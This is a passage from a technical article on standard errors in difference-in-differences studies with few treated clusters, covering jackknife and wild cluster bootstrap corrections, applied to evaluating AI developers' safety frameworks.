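Unequal size can make standard errors even smaller relative to the true uncertainty if larger companies get more weight. Pesaran and Xie work through an example with ten treated clusters, nine containing 20 observations each and one containing 200, with a correlation of 0.3 between errors in the same cluster. The standard formula understates the treated clusters' part of the variance by 65%, compared with about 5% if the ten clusters were equal in size. The formula can also overstate that part, as it does by 12% when only the nine small clusters have correlated errors. Still, if ten adopters are weighted by users and one has most of the users, the standard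 error could be as far too small as it would be with far fewer adopters.

### Staggered adoption

The problem remains when developers adopt at different dates. Alvarez and Ferman (2023), in *Extensions for Inference in Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Clusters*, consider estimators that measure each adopter's effect against the units that never adopt and then average the results. With few adopters, this average is unbiased, but as the number of non-adopters grows without limit, it converges to the true effect plus a weighted sum of the adopters' own errors, which does not average out.

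The size of each cohort now matters as well as the total number of adopters. If a cohort has only one developer, its estimated group-time effects absorb all of that developer's errors, and its residual is zero again. This happens in every one-developer cohort, however many there are. *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess, 2021) shows more generally that if effects can differ freely from one treated observation to the next, we cannot separate effect from error, and no unbiased estimate of the variance exists.

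They get around this by assuming, for the standard error only, that effects are equal within groups of treated observations. If the assumption is wrong, the standard error is too large in big samples, which is safer than being too small. By default, their software groups observations by cohort and period. If a cohort has only one developer, each group has only one observation and the residual is zero again, so an analyst would have to use broader groups.

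This matters for the record of published frameworks, where five of the six monthly cohorts contain only one developer each (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Naver and Magic). If the model estimated a separate effect for each cohort and period, the standard error would leave out these five developers' errors. They are the only adopters for which other framework publishers could serve as a comparison.

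Staggering also makes the group-time effects depend on one another, because the same non-adopters enter several of them. In the three-developer example, the never-adopting C enters all three effects and A enters two, as Karim and colleagues point out. Writing $A_2$ for A's outcome in period 2 and so on, the average of the three effects is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left[(A_2 + A_3 - 2A_1) + (B_3 - B_2) - 2(C_3 - C_1)\right].$$

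Suppose each company's error has a standard deviation of 3 points and is independent from period to period. The standard error of the average is then 4 points, as large as the true average effect of −4 in that example. Half of the variance comes from C, the company that never adopted the requirements. Treating the three effects as independent would give a standard error of about 3.5 points.

Methods that cluster by developer allow for this overlap, but they need many clusters. When Karim and colleagues tested fictitious laws with one adopting state at each of two dates, the default test's rejection rate rose from 30% with eight states to 38% with 32.

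### Where the missing information can come from

We cannot estimate the adopters' error variance from the adopters alone, so a valid method must use information from the non-adopters, from earlier periods, or from an assumption about the shape of the errors.

The simplest way to use the non-adopters is to assume that $\sigma_1^2$ equals $\sigma_0^2$ and estimate one variance from all companies together. In the simulation above, this gives roughly the correct 5% even with one adopter, because the assumption is true there and the errors are normal. More flexible methods don't assume normality, but they still require the non-adopters' errors to resemble the adopter's, or to differ in a way the analyst can model. This is a strong assumption when comparing, say, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which work under different laws and disclose different information. These methods also tend to need many non-adopters.

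We can estimate how much the adopter's outcome normally varies from its own earlier periods, which avoids comparing companies. If the outcome moved by 4 points in a typical quarter before adoption, a move of 5 points afterwards is weak evidence of an effect. This method assumes that past variability is a fair guide to present variability, which is doubtful in an industry that keeps changing how it trains models. It also needs a long history, and the safety index has had only four editions.

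Researchers can make up for having very few clusters by assuming more about the errors. Lau and Li (2025), in *Cluster-robust inference with a single treated cluster using the t-test*, construct a test that works with one treated cluster and as few as two untreated ones, without estimating any variance. The researcher must instead specify how large the treated cluster's variance could be relative to that of some of the untreated clusters. When there are several adopters, researchers can instead assume that the adopters' errors are symmetric, so that a positive error is as likely as a negative one of the same size. This allows the adopters' variances to differ, but the test has very little power when there are only a few adopters.

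Non-adopters and earlier periods contain no outcomes under the requirement, so they cannot be used to estimate how much its effect varies. If a testing duty helps in some circumstances and does nothing in others, that variation is also part of $\sigma_1^2$. Methods that use these data generally have to assume that the effect does not vary, or test only the sharp null hypothesis that the requirement changed nothing for any developer.

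The standard error can depend heavily on which observations are used to estimate it. Almeida, Athey and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Variances for Causal Panel Data Estimators*, reanalysed a well-known data set on German reunification, treating Germany in 1990 as the only treated observation. The standard error was 0.037 when they estimated it from other countries in the same year and 0.003 when they used Germany's own earlier years. This gap doesn't prove either figure wrong, since both approaches gave standard errors of about the right size on average in simulations based on seven real data sets. The two approaches make different assumptions about which observations are interchangeable.

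Alvarez and colleagues advise choosing the method whose assumptions are most credible in each case. If several seem reasonable, they suggest that a researcher can report the largest p-value. This keeps the rejection rate at or below 5% if at least one method is valid, but it can leave the test with very little power.

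## Simulations and reanalyses: how staggered methods perform with few clusters

Theory predicts that standard errors will be too small with few adopters, but not how badly a given method will perform on realistic data. Econometricians test this by applying the method to data where they already know the answer. In an early and influential example, *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?* (Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan, 2004) tested DiD on fictitious laws.

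### Invented laws

Bertrand and colleagues took survey data on women's wages in the 50 US states from 1979 to 1999. They picked 25 states and a starting year at random, then tested whether an imaginary law in those states had changed wages. Ordinary regression on individual women's wages found a significant effect 67.5% of the time. Allowing for shocks common to all women in the same state and year only lowered this to 44%. About 90% of the false findings were effects of 1% to 3%, a believable size for a real law.

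This happens because a state's wages can stay unusually high or low for years. Twenty-one annual figures from one state therefore contain much less information than 21 independent ones, and a law that stays in force once passed can easily coincide with one of these long swings. When the imaginary law switched on and off in random years, the rejection rate fell to 5%. The rate also fell with shorter histories. In simulations that resampled the states, it was 49% with 21 years of data, 8% with five years, and about 5% with two or three. For AI developers, this problem would be mild with a few yearly safety grades but could be serious with a long monthly series of test results.

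Clustering by state allows for these swings, but it needs enough states. The table gives rejection rates for a 5% test when half the states adopt on the same date. The last column gives the power of the before-and-after method against a true effect of 2%.

| States | Ordinary standard errors | Block bootstrap | Clustered by state | Before-and-after averages | Power of before-and-after averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
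| 50 | 49% | 7% | 6% | 5% | 16% |
| 20 | 39% | 13% | 6% | 5% | 9% |
| 10 | 44% | 23% | 8% | 5% | 7% |
| 6 | 38% | 44% | 12% | 7% | 7% |

The block bootstrap re-estimates the effect on random samples of whole states. It works well with 50 states, but with six it is no better than ordinary standard errors. The before-and-after method reduces each state to two averages and uses a cutoff suited to the number of states. When there is no effect, its rejection rate stays close to 5%, but with ten states it detects a real 2% effect only 7% of the time. For laws with staggered dates, Bertrand and colleagues averaged regression residuals instead. This variant's rejection rate was 5% with 20 or more states and 9% with six or ten.

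These figures come from a favourable design in which half the states always adopt, so even with six states there are three adopters and three non-adopters. A study with one adopter and many non-adopters would do much worse, as the 84% rejection rate found by Alvarez and colleagues indicates. In an earlier version of their paper, Bertrand and colleagues also suggested comparing the estimate for the real law with the estimates for invented laws, and reported that this works at any sample size. This is a form of permutation test, which has its own limits when there are very few developers.

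### Four newer methods with 30 to 100 clusters

Ulloa-Pérez and colleagues used artificial data resembling the Hawaiian payment reform to test four later methods that avoid forbidden comparisons. Each data set follows 500 to 5,000 people for five periods, in 30, 50 or 100 clusters of equal size. Clusters adopt in period 3, 4 or 5, with probabilities of 22%, 35% and 43%, so all have adopted by the last period and no comparison group remains. The adoption date depends on the cluster's characteristics, such as whether a clinic is urban or rural.

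They tried two versions of Callaway and Sant'Anna's method. One reweights the comparison units to resemble the adopters. The other, called *doubly robust*, also models how outcomes change, and it gives the right answer in large samples if either the weighting model or the outcome model is correct. The remaining methods were the interaction-weighted estimator, two-stage estimation and the Mundlak regression.

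Because these methods weight effects differently, Ulloa-Pérez and colleagues report each quantity in a scenario where the weights make no difference. The true effect varies by cohort and period in the scenario for group-time effects, begins one period late in the scenario for effects by time since adoption, and is constant in the scenario for the overall effect. The table summarises the coverage of the 95% intervals over 1,000 runs per setting.

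| Quantity | Callaway and Sant'Anna | Interaction-weighted | Two-stage | Mundlak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-time effects | Below 95% with 30 clusters, above with more | Not assessed | Not assessed | 60% to 85% with 30 clusters, never reaches 95% |
| Effect by time since adoption | Above 95% | Below 95% | Below 95% | Lowest |
| Overall effect | Below 95% | Below 95% | Below 95%, but closest | Below 95% |

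When coverage was too low, it rose with the number of clusters. With 1,000 runs, simulated coverage typically falls within one percentage point of a true coverage of 95%, so chance does not explain results of 60% to 85%.

The number of comparison clusters also mattered. With 30 clusters, about 23 had not yet adopted in period 3, but only about 13 in period 4. Estimates of the first cohort's effect were therefore more precise in period 3 than in period 4, and their intervals had better coverage. Frontier developers available for comparison similarly ran out as the February 2025 deadline approached.

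The Mundlak regression's estimates had the lowest mean squared error (average squared distance from the truth) in every scenario, but its intervals were the worst. An analyst could therefore reasonably keep its estimate and calculate the standard error another way.

### Why the intervals missed

Ulloa-Pérez and colleagues think the Mundlak regression's poor coverage is likely due to its software, which accounts for clustering when it fits the regression but not when it averages the coefficients into an effect. They report no run with that step corrected, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

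In their analysis of the real Hawaiian data, the choice of method affects the standard error much more than the estimate. The data cover 144,523 patients of 304 providers, and every method estimates that the reform reduced primary care visits by 0.15 to 0.17 per patient per year. But the standard error is 0.001 with the Mundlak regression (interval −0.15 to −0.14) and 0.06 with the interaction-weighted estimator (interval −0.30 to −0.05).

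Even the wider interval may be too narrow. The insurer chose which physician organisations would adopt early, but the analysis clusters by individual provider. If providers in the same organisation adopted together, there were fewer than 304 independent adoptions.

Coverage above 95% comes instead from the *simultaneous* intervals produced by the software for Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, which are wide enough for all of them to contain the true effects at once 95% of the time. With three independent estimates, each interval would need coverage of about 98.3%, so it would extend 2.39 standard errors either side instead of 1.96. An interval that wide would still cover the truth 95% of the time if the reported standard error were 18% too small. Good coverage for several effects at once therefore doesn't show that the standard errors are large enough. The same method's coverage fell below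 95% for the overall effect, which is a single number.

Some estimators were also biased, and no standard-error correction fixes that. In the constant-effect scenario, where the true effect is 2.00, estimates with 100 clusters and 5,000 people averaged 1.93 for two-stage estimation, 1.96 for the interaction-weighted method, and 2.00 for both the doubly robust and Mundlak methods.

One possible source of the bias is how the simulation makes adopters differ from non-adopters. Each personal or clinic characteristic affects the outcome more every period, and clinic characteristics also affect the adoption date. Two-stage estimation, as used here, assumes each characteristic's effect is constant over time, so it can't fully remove the resulting difference in trends. The same could happen with AI developers if, say, company size affects safety practices more each year.

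The bias of these two methods did not shrink as clusters were added, but standard errors generally do. If the bias equals one standard error, a 95% interval covers the true effect about 83% of the time. With four times as many clusters, the standard error would roughly halve, and coverage would fall to about 48%. In the simulations, coverage still improved between 30 and 100 clusters, which suggests that underestimated standard errors reduced coverage more than bias did over that range.

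*Two-Stage Differences in Differences* (2024), which proposes the two-stage method, extends the invented-law test to staggered dates over 42 years and reports that the method consistently has the best rejection rates. This fits the finding that two-stage estimation came closest to 95% coverage for the overall effect. But a method can have good coverage because its intervals are wide, and Ulloa-Pérez and colleagues advise against two-stage estimation in their setting because of its bias and large errors.

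A simplified formula can also make intervals unreliable. *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) tests one for Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, based on how much the estimated effects differ between cohorts. Across 2,304 staggered settings with equal effects, the intervals' coverage averaged 90.6% and was below 90% in a third of the settings. With only one cohort, the formula gives no standard error. The study recommends the bootstrap in the method's standard software, but Ulloa-Pérez and colleagues note that this bootstrap needs many clusters.

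### From thirty clusters to a dozen developers

The smallest design in the Hawaiian simulation has 30 clusters, while only twelve AI developers have published frameworks and only nine have safety-index grades. The simulation's smallest cohort would contain about seven clusters on average, whereas most cohorts of framework publishers contain one company. The simulation is good evidence that coverage gets worse with fewer clusters, but we can't use it to estimate coverage with nine developers.

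The artificial data are also easier to analyze than real data because they have no shocks common to a whole cluster in a single period. Each cluster does have a random effect, but it stays the same in every period, so it drops out of a DiD estimate. Adding shocks to whole clusters in single periods would make the clusters' changes noisier and make ignoring clustering a more serious mistake.

For few clusters, which here means about 30, Ulloa-Pérez and colleagues recommend the doubly robust method for group-time effects and effects by time since adoption, and the interaction-weighted method for the overall effect. The doubly robust method estimates each cluster's probability of adopting from its characteristics, which we can't do usefully with a cohort of one company. An analyst could still use the method without adjusting for characteristics, but would lose the feature that made it attractive.

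Coglianese and Fang (2026), in *An Evaluation of Difference-in-Differences Methods Using Placebo Event Studies*, come closer to the case of a single adopter. They ran more than 134,000 tests across 13 estimators. Each test estimated the effect of an invented event in one US state on an outcome such as unemployment or house prices. For example, one test compared Nebraska with other states to estimate the effect of an event invented for October 1998. Since the events were invented, a better estimator gives results closer to zero.

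No estimator consistently performed best. Methods designed for staggered adoption performed much like two-way fixed effects, which makes sense because a single adopter creates no forbidden comparisons. Methods that build a comparison group to match the adopter's past did much better in some cases and much worse in others. Coglianese and Fang suggest that the flexibility of these methods sometimes captures real differences between states and sometimes fits noise.

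The spread of estimates depended at least as much on which state was assigned the invented event as on the choice of estimator. Estimates varied less for large, diverse states such as Texas and Ohio than for unusual ones such as Nevada and Alaska, probably because the other states combined resemble Texas more than they resemble Alaska. This is a problem for any correction that uses non-adopters to judge how much an adopter's outcome normally varies. The test doesn't measure coverage, but if an AI developer that adopts the requirements is as unusual in its industry as Alaska is among states, the errors in its estimated effect will be larger than the non-adopters' errors suggest.

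### Power

In *How Much Should We Trust Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimates?*, Weiss (2024) simulated seven DiD methods on data resembling the 50 US states and found that many modern methods had coverage below 95%. The block bootstrap fixed many of these cases, but its rejection rate rose to 44% with six states in the older simulation, so it may not work for nine developers. Even when estimation was straightforward, Weiss's simulations had adequate power to detect an average effect only if it was at least half a standard deviation.

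Hollenbach and Egerod (2024), in *How many is enough?*, also simulated policies on real data from US states. The newer staggered methods needed effects of 10% to 15% to reach 80% power. That threshold applies to those state outcomes and would differ for a noisier or steadier measure. In a second exercise with data on publicly traded firms, even the most efficient methods generally needed more than 250 firms for reasonable power, depending on the outcome and the size of the effect.

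We can get a rough idea of the scale for AI developers from the comparison of two averages. Suppose all adopters start on the same date and errors are independent and normal, with the same known standard deviation $\sigma$ at every developer. Here $\sigma$ describes how much a developer's outcome changes for reasons unrelated to the requirement. For 80% power, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors, or

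$$2.8\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{N_1} + \frac{1}{N_0}}.$$

| Adopters | Non-adopters | Effect needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.9σ |
| 5 | 4 | 1.9σ |
| 12 | 10 | 1.2σ |

If compliance rates typically move by 4 points for unrelated reasons, the comparison of five developers with four could reliably detect only changes of about 7.5 points or more. In practice the analyst must estimate $\sigma$, which raises all three figures.

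Low power also makes significant results misleading. When the invented policy had a weak effect, Hollenbach and Egerod found that about 10% of the significant estimates had the wrong sign. On average, the significant estimates overstated the true effect by several hundred percent.

Suppose the true effect is a fall of 1.5 points and the standard error is 3 points. An estimate must be at least 5.9 points from zero to be significant, so every significant estimate is at least 3.9 times the size of the true effect. Only about 8% of estimates are significant, and they average about 7 points in size. Around 9% of them have the wrong sign, which would make a useful safety requirement look harmful. The exaggeration comes from looking only at significant results, and it occurs even when the standard error is correct. An analyst studying a few developers should therefore report the estimate and its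 interval whether or not the result is significant.

### Published studies under the newer methods

Simulation results depend on how the simulations are designed, so it helps to look at reanalyses of real studies too. In *Causal Panel Analysis under Parallel Trends*, Chiu, Lan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 102 articles published from 2017 to 2023 in three leading political science journals. Of the 64 that used two-way fixed effects, they could reproduce the main results of 49. Thirteen of the 49 have staggered adoption, and in 27 others units can also leave treatment.

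Chiu and colleagues re-estimated every study with an imputation estimator. No estimate changed sign, but the number of studies without a significant result at the 5% level rose from one to twelve, or 24% of the total. The standard error grew by 8% in the median study and 25% on average, and some estimates shrank. They could compare more of the new methods in eleven staggered studies, and in five of these, at least four of the new estimates were insignificant.

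They then relaxed the parallel trends assumption in the 42 studies with enough periods before treatment. First they subtracted the gap in trends already visible just before treatment, and the confidence interval then included zero in half the studies. Next they also let the gap shift in each later period by up to half the largest shift between neighbouring periods before treatment. Only eight of the 42 studies (19%) still had a significant effect.

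Chiu and colleagues conclude that many of the studies are underpowered after allowing for varying effects and imperfect parallel trends. But the 24% and 81% are not direct measures of power, because a result can also lose significance when the true effect is zero. A sizeable minority of the original results were close to the significance threshold, which suggests that journals favoured significant findings. Almost any re-estimation would make some of those results insignificant.

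These studies had far more data than a study of AI developers could have. The median number of units was 317, and only ten studies had fewer than 50. Two of those ten lost statistical significance when Chiu and colleagues changed only the standard errors, from clustered to bootstrapped, though both had been borderline.

Their test of parallel trends also requires several periods before adoption. The safety index has at most one earlier grade for each February 2025 adopter, so it can't show how far the adopters' trends normally drift from those of other developers.

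## Corrections that enlarge the standard error: jackknife and bootstrap

With few adopters, the default standard error is too small because it leaves out much of the adopters' own errors. The most direct correction is to keep the estimate and use the same data to calculate either a larger standard error or a stricter cutoff for significance. The jackknife and the wild cluster bootstrap both do this without a long history of data, but neither works well with a single adopter.

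### Leaving out one developer at a time

The cluster jackknife measures how much the estimate depends on each cluster. For developers it works as follows:

1. Estimate the effect with all $H$ developers.
2. Leave out one developer, recompute every group-time effect, and average them again.
3. Put that developer back, leave out the next, and continue until there are $H$ new estimates.
4. Square the difference between each new estimate and the original, add up the squares, multiply by $(H-1)/H$, and take the square root.

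Karim and colleagues propose this for Callaway and Sant'Anna's method. In symbols, the variance is

$$\frac{H-1}{H}\left[(\hat\theta_{-1} - \hat\theta)^2 + (\hat\theta_{-2} - \hat\theta)^2 + \dots + (\hat\theta_{-H} - \hat\theta)^2\right],$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the estimate with every developer included and $\hat\theta_{-h}$ is the estimate without developer $h$.

The comparison of two averages shows why the jackknife gives a larger standard error. If one of $N_1$ adopters lies 6 points from the adopters' average, it contributes $6/N_1$ points of uncertainty under the usual formula. Leaving that adopter out moves the average by $6/(N_1-1)$ points, which is more. If we ignore the factor $(H-1)/H$, the jackknife's estimate of the adopters' part of the variance is on average $N_1/(N_1-1)$ times the true value. With five adopters, the jackknife estimate averages 125% of the true value and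 the usual estimate averages 80%. With two adopters, the figures are 200% and 50%.

### Fictitious laws with two adoption dates

Karim and colleagues tested the jackknife on 547,818 observations of American women's earnings from 1979 to 1999. In each run they drew eight consecutive years and 8, 16, 24 or 32 states at random. They pretended that some of the states adopted a law in the fourth year and an equal number in the sixth. They then estimated the law's effect with Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, adjusting for age and education. With 2,400 runs per design, the measured rejection rate can differ by chance from a true rate of 5% by about 0.9 percentage points in either direction.

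| States | Adopters per date | Default | Multiplier bootstrap | Jackknife |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 30% | 31% | 9% |
| 8 | 2 | 18% | 18% | 4% |
| 8 | 3 | 21% | 21% | 5% |
| 16 | 1 | 33% | 35% | 13% |
| 16 | 4 | 11% | 12% | 5% |
| 32 | 1 | 38% | 40% | 16% |
| 32 | 2 | 20% | 20% | 9% |
| 32 | 4 | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| 32 | 12 | 9% | 9% | 5% |

The default test rejected too often in every design, and its lowest rejection rate was about 8%. The jackknife did much better, with a rejection rate close to 5% whenever there were enough adopters. Dropping the adjustment for age and education hardly changed the results.

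Surprisingly, the jackknife performed worse with more states. With one adopter per date, its rejection rate rose from 9% with 8 states to 16% with 32. Two adopters per date were enough with 8 states but not with 32.

This is probably because the adopters' entire contribution to the standard error depends on one number, the gap between their average effects. With one adopter per date, the early adopter contributes five group-time effects (years 4 to 8), with average $\bar A$, and the late adopter contributes three (years 6 to 8), with average $\bar B$. The overall estimate is $(5\bar A + 3\bar B)/8$. Leaving out the early adopter moves it by five-eighths of the gap between $\bar A$ and $\bar B$, and leaving out the late adopter moves it by three-eighths. If the adopters' errors happen to be similar, their contribution to the standard error is close to zero.

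The six non-adopters among eight states also add a good deal to the standard error, which makes a small gap less of a problem, but the 30 non-adopters among 32 states add little. With 32 states, the cutoff for significance also falls from 2.36 to 2.04 standard errors, because the software bases it on the total number of states.

In the limiting case, which compares the average of two adopters with the average of an unlimited number of non-adopters, the jackknife lowers the usual test's rejection rate only from 40% to 22%. The rate stays this high because the jackknife's variance estimate varies so much from sample to sample that it is often far too small.

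The eight-state designs are the relevant ones for AI developers, and those with two adopters per date gave good results. But the fictitious laws had no effect in any state, so the experiment doesn't show how the jackknife performs when a requirement changes one company's behavior much more than another's.

### Why the multiplier bootstrap changes little

Callaway and Sant'Anna's software offers a *multiplier bootstrap* as an alternative to the default standard error. The bootstrap calculates each cluster's contribution to the error of the estimate. It then multiplies each contribution by a random weight with mean 0 and variance 1, adds the products to the estimate, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results gives the standard error.

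This bootstrap never re-estimates the effect. Because its weights are independent with variance 1, the variance of its results is the sum of the squared contributions, which the default formula already calculates. If a lone adopter's contribution is zero, it stays zero whatever its weight. The two columns in the table differ mainly because the bootstrap uses a finite number of random draws.

Both methods also use the cutoff of 1.96, which is only right with many clusters.

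### Companies that adopt alone

The jackknife has problems when a cohort has only one member. In the three-developer example, leaving out A deletes both of A's group-time effects, so the average is B's effect alone. Leaving out B leaves only A's effects. Leaving out C, the only non-adopter, leaves nothing to compare the adopters with, so the jackknife can't be calculated.

Adding a second non-adopter, D, makes the calculation possible. Suppose D's compliance rate falls by 2 points a period, like C's. With everyone included the estimate is −4. Without A it is −2, without B it is −5, and without C or D it stays at −4. The jackknife standard error is

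$$\sqrt{\tfrac{3}{4}\,(2^2 + 1^2 + 0 + 0)} \approx 1.9 \text{ points}.$$

These data contain no noise, because every company follows its trend exactly. The whole standard error comes from the difference between A's effects and B's. Some of that difference exists only because A adopted earlier, so its effect has had longer to grow.

The standard error is too large if the aim is to measure what happened at these two companies, but differences between adopters are a real source of uncertainty when predicting the requirement's effect on other companies. Karim and colleagues point out that the sensitivity can be informative, but they advise checking whether the jackknife makes sense for a given pattern of adoption.

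For published safety frameworks, five of the six monthly cohorts have one member. Leaving out Anthropic, for example, removes every effect estimate for the longest-standing framework. For the accord signed at the White House, the comparison group of large American developers is Amazon and Microsoft, so leaving out either one leaves the other as the only comparison.

### One state that drove an estimate

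The leave-one-out estimates are useful even to an analyst who doesn't trust the standard error calculated from them. Karim and colleagues re-examined the effect of minimum-wage increases on teenage employment between 2001 and 2007, using county data from 29 states. They estimated a fall of about 5%, with a default standard error of 0.017 and a p-value of 0.004. The jackknife raised the standard error to 0.196 and the p-value to 0.80.

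Almost all of this change came from Indiana, which had not raised its minimum wage. Leaving out Indiana changed the estimate from −0.049 to +0.148, while leaving out any other state kept it negative and close to the original. Indiana accounts for about 97% of the jackknife variance.

Dropping Indiana from the sample altogether raises the default standard error to 0.139 and the jackknife standard error to 0.516, and neither result is significant. Indiana was of middling size, so its share of the data would not have revealed its influence. An analyst with four non-adopting AI developers should expect at least one of them to have this much influence, and should publish the estimates obtained by leaving out each developer in turn.

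In a second example, on 13 states that adopted punitive policies towards drug use in pregnancy, the jackknife raised the standard error by only about a tenth, but that still increased the p-value from 0.038 to 0.069.

### A better cutoff

Hansen (2024), in *Standard Errors for Difference-in-Difference Regression*, proposes a jackknife whose variance estimate is never too small on average, whatever the number of adopters or the sizes of the clusters. It drops the factor $(H-1)/H$ and keeps every cluster in the sum, including those whose removal makes the effect impossible to estimate. Common software skips those clusters, which can make the standard error far too small.

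When only one company adopts, removing it leaves no data on the effect. Hansen's method then uses the smallest coefficients that fit the remaining data, which sets the effect to zero. Leaving out the adopter therefore changes the estimate by its full size, so the standard error is about as large as the estimate and the t-statistic is always close to 1. The estimate is never statistically significant, however large the effect is, and the confidence interval is uninformative but not misleading. Hansen compares this to estimating an average from a single observation with unknown variance.

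With two or more adopters, the remaining problem is the cutoff. A variance estimate made from only one or two independent differences needs a much larger cutoff than the total number of clusters suggests. Hansen calculates two numbers from the design. The *adjusted degrees of freedom*, $K$, measure how many independent pieces of information the variance estimate effectively contains. The scale $a$ measures how much too large the jackknife standard error tends to be. The 95% interval is then

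$$\hat\theta \pm \frac{t_K}{a} \times \text{jackknife standard error},$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the estimated effect and $t_K$ is the usual cutoff from the t-distribution with $K$ degrees of freedom. Calculating $K$ and $a$ requires an assumption about the errors, and Hansen uses the simplest one, that they are independent with equal variance.

Hansen tested the method on 20,000 simulated data sets per setting, with all adopters starting on the same date. The table shows coverage when the effect varied strongly between individuals, which violates the assumption behind $K$ and $a$.

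| Clusters | Adopters | Usual standard error | Jackknife, usual cutoff | Jackknife, adjusted cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 89% | 93% | 91% |
| 10 | 2 | 70% | 83% | 94% |
| 10 | 1 | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 4 | 83% | 89% | 95% |
| 200 | 2 | 61% | 78% | 95% |

In all of Hansen's experiments, including ones with skewed errors and very unequal clusters, the adjusted interval's coverage never fell below 91%. An older correction by Bell and McCaffrey, which rescales the residuals and adjusts the degrees of freedom, did nearly as well with two to four adopters, but its coverage in the setting above was 17% with one adopter out of ten.

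To apply these formulas to the comparisons available for AI developers, suppose all adopters start on the same date and each company's change has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$.

| Adopters | Non-adopters | $K$ | Cutoff, in jackknife standard errors | Typical interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 19.2 | 2.0 | ±0.9σ |
| 5 | 4 | 6.5 | 2.1 | ±1.6σ |
| 6 | 2 | 1.4 | 4.8 | ±5.3σ |

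If compliance rates typically move by 4 points for unrelated reasons, the comparison of five companies with four gives an interval of about 6.5 points either side of the estimate. Comparing the accord's six signatories with Amazon and Microsoft gives about 21 points either side, which is too wide to be useful.

The adjustment can make published findings with similar numbers of clusters statistically insignificant. Hansen re-examined a result based on eight clusters, from a study of whether mixing poor children into elite schools reduced rich students' discrimination against them. The standard error tripled, from 0.065 to 0.194, and the p-value rose from 0.006 to 0.121. The adjusted degrees of freedom were 2.4, compared with 7 under the usual method. Another result from the same study, based on 68 clusters, stayed highly significant although its standard error grew by almost half.

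Hansen developed this method for two-way fixed effects regression, which includes forbidden comparisons when adoption is staggered, but expects the general ideas to carry over to other estimators. Karim and colleagues apply the jackknife to a method designed for staggered adoption, but they use the usual cutoff. An analyst studying frameworks adopted at different dates would therefore have to work out $K$ and $a$ for that method, or accept a test that still rejects too often with one adopter per date.

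### The wild cluster bootstrap

The wild cluster bootstrap leaves the standard error alone and replaces the cutoff. MacKinnon and Webb (2017), in *Pitfalls when Estimating Treatment Effects Using Clustered Data*, set out the procedure:

1. Calculate the t-statistic, which is the estimate divided by its clustered standard error.
2. Fit the model again on the assumption that the policy has no effect, and keep the residuals.
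3. For each cluster, toss a coin. On heads keep all of its residuals as they are, and on tails reverse all their signs.
4. Add these residuals to the fitted values to make an artificial data set, and calculate its t-statistic.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. The p-value is the share of artificial t-statistics that are further from zero than the real one.

Giving all of a cluster's residuals the same sign preserves the correlation within it. This method re-estimates both the effect and its standard error in each artificial dataset, unlike the multiplier bootstrap. Ideally, if the standard error is too small in the real data, it is also too small in the artificial data, so the comparison remains fair.

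That reasoning fails with one or two adopters, and whether the test rejects too often or too rarely depends on step 2. The version above *imposes the null*, which means it calculates residuals as if the policy had no effect. A lone adopter's residuals then contain its entire difference from the other companies. If the real t-statistic is large, reversing the signs of those residuals produces artificial t-statistics that are also large, so the real one doesn't look unusual. In simulations with 12 clusters and one adopter, MacKinnon and Webb found that a 5% test rejected a true null hypothesis about once in 10,000 runs. Such a test would almost never detect a real effect either.

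The other version keeps the estimated effect in the model. The lone adopter's residuals then sum to zero over the treated periods, even after their signs are flipped. The artificial data therefore leave out the adopter's main source of error and produce t-statistics that are too small. The real t-statistic looks extreme by comparison, so the test rejects a true null hypothesis far too often. With one adopter, doubling the number of clusters to 24 made this over-rejection worse.

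MacKinnon and Webb recommend running the bootstrap both with and without the null imposed, and treating a sharp disagreement as a warning. Their example is a study of early voting in US elections, in which New Jersey was the only state to repeal its early-voting law. The p-value for the repeal's effect on the Democratic vote was 0.423 with the null imposed and 0.000 without. When the two versions agree, a very severe error is unlikely, but the rejection rate may still be wrong.

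With three or more adopters out of about a dozen clusters of equal size, the version that imposes the null usually worked well in these simulations. But Hansen found that with ten clusters, two adopters and strongly varying effects, its intervals had 69% coverage, no better than intervals based on the usual standard error. With three adopters, coverage was 83%. Hansen attributes the difference to the earlier simulations' use of the same error variance in all clusters. Safety requirements probably affect some developers more than others, so Hansen's lower figures seem the safer guide.

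*Randomization Inference* (2024), a survey of a related family of tests, describes the only theoretical analysis its authors know of for the method with a small, fixed number of clusters. The analysis requires the explanatory variables to be distributed similarly in every cluster, but in DiD one of those variables is the adoption indicator, which is always zero for a company that never adopts. Roth and colleagues caution that the method may also do poorly with few treated clusters.

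### How many coin tosses there are

Having few developers also limits how small the bootstrap p-value can be. With $H$ clusters there are only $2^H$ patterns of heads and tails, which is 512 for the nine companies in the safety index. All heads reproduces the real data, and all tails gives a t-statistic of the same size with the opposite sign. If the analyst counts these ties, the smallest possible p-value is $2/2^H$. That is 0.4% with nine developers, 3.1% with six and 6.3% with five, so with five developers no result can be significant at the 5% level.

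MacKinnon and Webb (2020), in *When and How to Deal with Clustered Errors in Regression Models*, warn that with fewer than ten clusters there may be too few patterns of bootstrap weights for a reliable p-value. They recommend Webb's scheme, which draws each weight from six values instead of two. With nine developers, this gives about ten million patterns and a less coarse p-value. It doesn't solve the problem of few adopters, because the residuals still come from the same nine companies.

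The *ordinary* wild bootstrap randomly keeps or flips the sign of each observation's residual separately. The artificial data it creates therefore ignore the correlation within clusters, but the t-statistic still allows for it. This method can work very well even with one or two adopters if all clusters have the same size and the same pattern of correlation. An analyst can easily make the clusters equal in size by using one figure per AI developer per quarter. The assumption of equal correlation is much harder to defend, so the analyst should test the method on simulated data of the same shape as the real data before trusting it.

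The block bootstrap, which resamples whole developers, is a poor choice when there is only one adopter. With nine developers, about 35% of the resamples would not include the adopter and would have to be thrown away.

### Imputation estimators

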